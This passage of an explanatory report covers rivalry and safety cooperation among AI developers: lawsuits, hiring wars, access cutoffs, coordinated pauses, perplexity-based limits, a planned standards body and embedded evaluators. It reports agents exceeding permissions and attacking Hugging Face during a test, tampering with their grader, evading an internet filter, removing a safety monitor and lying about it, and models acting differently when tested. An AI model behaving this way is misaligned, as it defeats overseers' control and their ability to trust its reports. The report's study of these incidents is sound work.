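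At this stage of a case, a judge asks whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true. Lin ruled only that xAI hadn't alleged enough to blame OpenAI, and didn't decide whether anyone took xAI's secrets. If her reasoning is upheld on appeal, it should also reassure safety researchers who want to tell a new employer, in general terms, what went wrong at the old one.

### The suit over ChatGPT on the iPhone

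In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas. They claimed Apple had built ChatGPT into its devices on exclusive terms and ranked X and rival chatbots, such as xAI's Grok, unfairly low in its app store. Apple said the arrangement was not exclusive, and OpenAI called Musk's suits an attempt to hobble a rival, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* (2026).

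Apple settled on confidential terms and left the case in September 2026. The judge ruled that OpenAI couldn't see the terms because they weren't relevant to the claims against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. OpenAI has asked him to decide the case in its favor without a trial. If he refuses, a jury trial will begin on 15 March 2027 and is expected to last three or four days, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

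| Case | Main allegation | What the court decided | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable mission | Musk sued too late | Antitrust claims, OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk's planned appeal |
| xAI v. OpenAI | OpenAI gained trade secrets through former xAI staff | xAI didn't allege enough facts | xAI's appeal, OpenAI's costs |
| X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI | Building ChatGPT into iPhones shut out Grok | Nothing yet on whether this was illegal | Trial set for March 2027 |

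None of the three suits is about model safety, but they still affect it a little, because people who expect a competitor's lawyers to read their emails have a reason not to write down their doubts. But Musk's suit is also the main reason outsiders know about the founders' emails and the details of the 2023 merger talks.

### Meta's offers

Developers hired each other's researchers long before 2025. OpenAI alleges that Musk had some of its engineers work at Tesla in 2017, hired one of them to Tesla, and tried to recruit more as he left OpenAI. Recruiting involved far larger sums after June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory.

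Altman said on his brother's podcast that month that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. His account is weak evidence, because he was trying to keep his staff and benefited from making Meta look desperate. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had offers on that scale, and that these weren't simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who left OpenAI for Meta, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus.

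Journalists later reported larger packages. Wired wrote that Meta had offered some OpenAI researchers up to $300 million over four years. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch refused at first but joined Meta in October. Much of this money would have been in shares, so what each person received would depend on Meta's share price and how long they stayed.

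Zuckerberg named 11 new researchers when he announced the laboratory on 30 June, including seven from OpenAI. By late August Meta had hired about 50 people, including more than 20 from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three from xAI and two from Anthropic. It then froze hiring. At least two of the recruits returned to OpenAI after less than a month. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division.

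Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that losing colleagues to Meta felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. Dario Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers, because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues who hadn't received one. Few of the people who moved to Meta were known for safety research, so the direct damage to safety work was probably small, but losing several of its best engineers puts a company under more pressure to hurry.

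### Windsurf and non-compete terms

OpenAI agreed in the spring of 2025 to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for programmers, for about $3 billion. The deal stalled, reportedly because OpenAI didn't want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology under their partnership agreement. When OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate ran out in July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and licensed its technology, for about $2.4 billion in all. Because Google didn't buy the company, it avoided the antitrust review that a takeover might have brought. Cognition, a smaller company, bought the rest of Windsurf three days after Google's deal.

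Companies can't easily stop such moves in California, where nearly all non-compete agreements have long been void. Britain allows them within limits. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes in London that kept some researchers from joining a rival for six months, and senior ones for up to a year, while still paying them. These terms slow the spread of new methods between developers, but they also keep any safety researcher they cover from helping to make models safer during that time.

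OpenAI restricted what people could say after leaving rather than where they could work. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement within days, and Altman said he was embarrassed by it. The requirement was arguably worse for safety than a non-compete, because it applied even to people who wanted to warn the public rather than work for a competitor.

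### When safety researchers change companies

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks and started a team there on similar problems. Three months later John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also went to Anthropic to concentrate on making models safe, but left after about six months.

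The researchers took their knowledge with them, but the team they left broke up. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. This is one person's estimate, and OpenAI has since hired more safety staff. Researchers also move in the other direction. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its work on severe risks.

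The best public data cover technical staff in general rather than safety researchers in particular. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The equivalent ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to one. SignalFire also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If safety researchers move in the same pattern, they are becoming concentrated at Anthropic.

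That could be worse than an even spread. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and each has ten safety researchers and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. All ten then leave one company for the other. The first company's risk rises to 50%, and the second's falls only to 15%, because the extra ten people add less than the first ten did. If p is the chance that the second company wins, the overall risk is

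$$0.15p+0.5(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5 that comes to 32.5%. The move makes the world safer only if the second company is at least 86% likely to win. The calculation uses invented numbers and assumes that researchers help only their own employer. In practice they publish much of their work, and a company that ignored its safety staff may lose little when they leave. Leike complained of roughly that treatment at his former employer, so his move may well have been worthwhile even if a general migration wouldn't be.

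### Cutting off a rival's access

In early June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Windsurf's chief executive said he had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf's customers got Claude back after Cognition bought the company, which suggests that the expected sale to OpenAI was the main reason for the cut.

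At the start of August, Wired reported that Anthropic had also ended OpenAI's access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesman said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI said testing other companies' models to measure progress and improve safety was standard practice, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic then said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

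Less than four weeks after the news broke, both companies published the results of their cross-evaluation. Anthropic evidently saw no contradiction between refusing to help OpenAI write software and letting it look for flaws in Claude. But OpenAI can use the same test result to make ChatGPT safer or to market it against Claude.

After SpaceX bought Cursor, another coding tool, OpenAI similarly announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because of the change of owner. It proposed 12 November as the date, which gave Cursor's customers about eleven weeks to prepare, compared with less than one for Windsurf's. OpenAI's position is much the same as Kaplan's was, since Cursor now belongs to the company that owns xAI. Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time.

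Each of these decisions makes commercial sense, and safety doesn't seem to have played much part in any of them. But together they make a developer's access to a rival's models depend on that rival's goodwill. An outside group that tests models for safety can buy access like anyone else, but a competitor would break the terms by doing so without permission.

### Advertisements and political committees

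In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic responded in early February with television commercials, made for the Super Bowl, in which someone asks a chatbot for personal advice and gets a sales pitch in the middle of the answer. The commercials ended with a promise that Claude would have no advertisements. Altman said he had laughed but called the campaign "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. He also said Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. At a summit in New Delhi later that month, when Prime Minister Modi had the executives on stage join hands, Altman and Amodei stood side by side but did not hold each other's hands.

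This is normal competition between consumer brands, though more personal than usual. The political conflict is more serious because it is about the rules for everyone. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its main backers. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier developers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta has funded its own political committees.

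Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, and Anthropic were paying for opposite sides in the same elections. Brockman gave the money himself, and OpenAI as a company did not donate to Leading the Future, so this was not simply OpenAI against Anthropic. Askell and colleagues argued that regulation could make it less risky for developers to cooperate, so the two sides were fighting over something that might help them both. But a company can sincerely think a particular law is bad, and Leading the Future says it wants one national standard instead of many state ones.

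### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Early in 2026 it asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. As Desmarais recounts, the administration labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the department.

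To a critic, this matches the pattern in the haulage table, where one firm keeps a safety rule and its competitor takes the contract. Altman disputed that, saying OpenAI's agreement contained the same two limits. He also asked the department to offer those terms to every developer and opposed the supply-chain label. Others objected that the limits seemed to depend on what existing law prohibited, which would leave gaps where the law was permissive. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added firmer wording on surveillance. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei accused OpenAI of misleading people about the deal. He then apologized for the message's tone.

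If OpenAI got the same limits Anthropic had sought, it gave up no safety to win the contract, and the government punished Anthropic for terms it then accepted from OpenAI. Otherwise, OpenAI gained from Anthropic's caution. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true from the extracts OpenAI published, because much depends on how the department interprets them.

In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They signed as individuals and argued that punishing a company for its safety limits would discourage open debate about the risks of AI. Later that month Judge Lin, who was also hearing xAI's suit, temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

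Anthropic's refusal is one of the clearest cases of yielding by any developer, since it risked its government business to keep two limits. The refusal cost the company less than it could have. Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favor of Claude, and that investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion in April, as much as OpenAI. A careful firm can earn more than the 0 in the haulage table if its customers notice its caution. But few safety decisions get that kind of publicity, and a company that quietly spends an extra month on testing can't expect to gain subscribers for it.

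### Whether hostility reduced safety cooperation

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model of an AI race, enmity makes a team take fewer precautions with its own AI. With a capability gap of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and increases the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. The model doesn't include joint research, but Askell and colleagues' reasoning about trust implies that such research should shrink as the feuds grow.

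It mostly didn't.

| Period | Conflict | Joint safety work |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | Meta hires from OpenAI and others; Anthropic cuts off Windsurf and OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models; staff of both, Google DeepMind and Meta sign the warning about written reasoning |
| February to April 2026 | Advertisements, political committees, the Pentagon | Employees of OpenAI and Google back Anthropic in court; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share information about copied models |
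| August and September 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of Cursor's access | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body |

One reason is that lawyers, salespeople and chief executives had the quarrels, while researchers who often knew each other from earlier jobs did most of the joint work. Recruitment may even have helped, since a researcher who has worked at two developers has friends at both. The companies also chose low-risk forms of cooperation, which can survive a lot of ill will.

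In the model, enmity means minding a rival's success. Insults and lawsuits are not enmity in this sense, since a company can sue for money without caring who builds AGI. Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, but SpaceXAI later sold Anthropic a very large amount of computing power. If he thought Anthropic's success would be as bad as a disaster, he wouldn't have helped it at any price.

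The worst relationship, between OpenAI and xAI, fits the prediction better. The two companies have spent years in court and have never tested each other's models under an agreement like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI has also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum and received poor grades for safety. But xAI has done little joint safety work with Google or Anthropic either, and it wasn't suing them, so its general habits probably explain its lack of cooperation more than its feud with OpenAI does. Meta also got poor grades, though it belongs to the Forum and its main offense against the others was hiring their staff.

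Hostility may have done more damage to cooperation that required trust. OpenAI and Anthropic completed their 2025 pilot but apparently gave up on the binding contract they discussed in 2026. The loss of access, the commercials and the Pentagon deal came between those two attempts. At least some of this probably made the lawyers more careful. But the known obstacles, copied models and legal liability, would also worry companies on good terms, and nobody involved has publicly blamed the feud.

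## 2023–2026: attempts to slow down together

The first well-known attempt to slow down all the developers at once came from an outside group, the Future of Life Institute. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted all the key developers to join the pause and outsiders to be able to verify it. The developers were to spend the time agreeing on shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. If they couldn't arrange a pause quickly, the institute said, governments should impose one.

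### What happened after the 2023 letter

More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two signatories, Musk and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, ran AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

No major developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but criticized the letter for lacking technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and the company released its first model, Grok, in November.

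Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk arguably kept to the letter's terms, but they didn't require him to slow down. The limit was the level of the best model on the market, so a company that was behind could work at full speed until it caught up. Musk later said he hadn't expected anyone to pause.

Later that year, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* a pause that would begin when a model failed a safety test instead of on a fixed date. A developer whose model turned out to have dangerous capabilities would stop certain work and tell the others, who would stop related work too. They would all resume only once they had met a safety threshold.

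Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, he says, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research, but the 2023 letter calling for a pause also asked for shared rules and outside audits. The companies could have started on those with weak models, but in late 2026 they were still discussing who should write the rules.

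### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the program that graded them. Anthropic disclosed less severe cases in which its own models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. Amodei thinks the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it changed what several executives were willing to say in public.

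That month Hassabis proposed an American body to set standards for AI. According to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, he thought it could be a partnership with the government or an industry self-regulator like the one American stockbrokers have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began meeting in a working group the same month, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

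In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. By this wording, they wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not ask their employers to begin one. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given capability level. It suggests that starting with rules in one country may be more realistic than waiting for an international agreement.

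On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in an essay, "An Alien Mind", that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, three days earlier.

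In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Pachocki wrote that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. But he said this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

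Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

He did not ask anyone to stop training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. An extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could, he thought, greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

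- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because it might otherwise be illegal.
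- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, embedded evaluators. They reduce a company's secrecy and may embarrass it, but they don't by themselves delay its models. Agreed limits on progress would cause delays, but Amodei proposed those only for all the companies together.

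Altman replied that he agreed about pacing, that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and that it would also accept embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Zuckerberg was the least enthusiastic, implying on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

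Musk's version would miss much of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so withholding a model from customers would not have prevented the attack. Companies that kept their best models private could also race without anyone noticing.

### The pauses, and what rivals released meanwhile

OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work before Amodei wrote. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release, and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

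On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had also paused other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools, which it defined broadly, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

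| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Rivals' releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash (21 August) |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments, disclosed on 31 August | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
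| OpenAI | Work with tools on its most capable models | From late September, until it trusted new safeguards | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, reported on 28 September | Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | From November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 November) |

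No developer visibly waited for another. Some of these releases are weak evidence of this, since Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's wider pause was public, and Google restricted access to Argon at first. A company can also slow its training and still release models it has already finished. But no developer is known to have cited a rival's pause as a reason to hold back. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the other developers would have stopped related work as soon as they heard about the danger.

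The pauses also barely interrupted the companies' releases. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its pause.

These pauses were mostly for the companies' own security. OpenAI had reason to stop because further break-ins could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. It did not ask any rival to stop with it.

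OpenAI came closer to yielding when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a planned release for safety. It did not yield to a rival, though, and its loss was probably modest. Many customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and by 17 November Willison was comparing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. Eight weeks earlier, according to Stan, Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Anthropic could lose more from its November pause than OpenAI did from shelving the model, depending on how long the pause lasts.

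### A limit that every developer could measure

If developers are to slow down together, they need to agree on what counts as too far. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing a shared limit partly on how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that, in a test text of N tokens, the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came i-th. Its log-perplexity is

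$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower L is better, and e⁻ᴸ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the right tokens. OpenAI measured its models on parts of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The scores and abilities below come from Pachocki's essay, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarizes it, and the percentages follow from the formula.

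| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects important new ones |

Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They would then set the next limit and milestone. They would also agree on how to test a new model, and how to look for holes in its developer's argument that it is safe, before anyone uses it.

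Pachocki wants to act quickly because he thinks AI could trigger a flood of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts monitoring would improve as fast. Monitoring already has problems. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

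In his essay calling for industry-wide limits on AI models, OpenAI's chief scientist did not say what the first limit should be or give a starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He had also said at a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, although OpenAI's safety policy has allowed this since April 2025. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal when it appeared. Other companies' scores weren't available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

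OpenAI put itself at a disadvantage by publishing its scores, because competitors can now see its progress more clearly. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked it for accepting that disadvantage and quoted Kokotajlo's comment that this was more than Anthropic had done. Publishing the scores is still a form of information sharing, though, and OpenAI has promised to stop at a limit only if others agree to one.

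The measure is also hard to compare across companies, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose a test text makes 100 tokens in one company's system and 80 longer ones in another's, and both models predict the whole text equally well, with a total loss of 80. The first model's loss per token is 0.8 and the second's is 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but only if everyone tested on the same text and nobody had trained on it.

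A bigger problem is that perplexity doesn't capture most of what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and was far more capable. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning adds ability without lowering perplexity, which is presumably why he also wants limits based on "other measurements".

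Deciding where to set the limit would also be hard. Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones to appear. A dangerous ability might therefore appear before a model reached a limit of 0.70. Even so, perplexity is probably a better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computing power.

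### The planned Standards Authority

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Prothom Alo adds that it is meant to turn the companies' existing promises into specific, testable standards. The three companies hadn't decided whether it should also test models itself. One argument for having it do so is that the US government's testing center may lack the money and expertise to test the most advanced models.

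The companies approached at least two people with White House experience about running it. Sriram Krishnan was an adviser on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden.

The companies copied the idea from FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, but they have not copied what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a broker that it expels loses its business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to etnet, Altman thought the leading laboratories had to set up a standards body even without the government. As of late September, the companies hadn't explained how the body would punish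 a member.

Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not part of the plan. The absence of Meta and xAI matters most, because they had the worst safety grades of the five main developers and might gain customers if the other three accepted delays. A standard among three companies could still pressure the rest, for example if large customers or insurers began to require it. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticized the idea of AI companies policing themselves.

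In September The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. At least one news aggregator said in October that it had already launched, but no reliable source seems to have confirmed this, and the companies don't appear to have announced a launch by early December. When Altman endorsed Pachocki's proposal in late November, he cited the companies' agreement under the White House Accord to develop standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. One might expect him to have mentioned the new body if it had existed.

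### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the one part of Amodei's plan that has clearly begun. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team of six from METR had started work with access like an employee's. They have Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

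METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data. If METR thinks a removal is unjustified, it can say so publicly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

METR was the only evaluator with this much freedom in October. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, which gives it a different reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

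OpenAI has chosen four evaluators of its own, including Apollo Research. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside the company because testing a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and it may behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. It is less clear whether OpenAI's evaluators had begun this kind of daily work by December.

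In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs called the METR arrangement a real step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge it by whether the team grows as the models improve.

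Even a much larger team of evaluators would only check and report, since Amodei did not propose giving them the power to stop a training run. But they could help with one of the hardest parts of slowing down together, which is knowing whether a rival that claims to have stopped really has. That would require every leading developer to have evaluators, and METR to be free to tell one company what another is doing.

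### Who would gain from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him or his industry set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, a position in which a company might want everyone to slow down.

Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader's capability is 100, the follower's is 80, and each gains 10 a month, so the follower is two months behind. If both agree to gain only 5 a month, the follower is four months behind, and the leader can sell the better model for longer. If they instead agree to stop at 120, the leader gets there in two months and the follower catches up two months later.

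Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, while Pachocki proposed levels that no one may cross. According to Willison, GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring slightly below Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks in mid-November, so each man's proposal suited his own company's position. That may be a coincidence, since the gap was small and either company could soon be ahead. But Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", presenting it more as a way to keep an advantage than to give one up.

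A slowdown by American companies might also let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei insists that this must not happen, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants tighter restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. If these measures work, the American lead gives the companies time to spend on safety. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a modest slowdown to matter much.

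The same measures make agreement with China harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. This criticism was predictable, since he proposed both to cooperate with China and to keep it behind. The American and Chinese governments have nonetheless agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

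President Trump rejected the slowdown, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei had already written in his September essay that companies should work on standards voluntarily in the meantime, because laws can take time to pass. In his second essay, in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely.

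Amodei's sharpest critics dispute that last belief. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. An extra year or two might not be enough if Amodei is wrong. If he is right, the companies could do much of what he asks now, but each would risk losing ground to rivals that didn't.

A law would remove that risk, at least among American companies. The chances of passing one improved in November, when the Democrats made large gains in Congress. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicts renewed efforts to write AI safety rules, but Trump opposes broad restrictions and can veto them.

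## 2021–2026: whether antitrust law allows rivals to agree on safety

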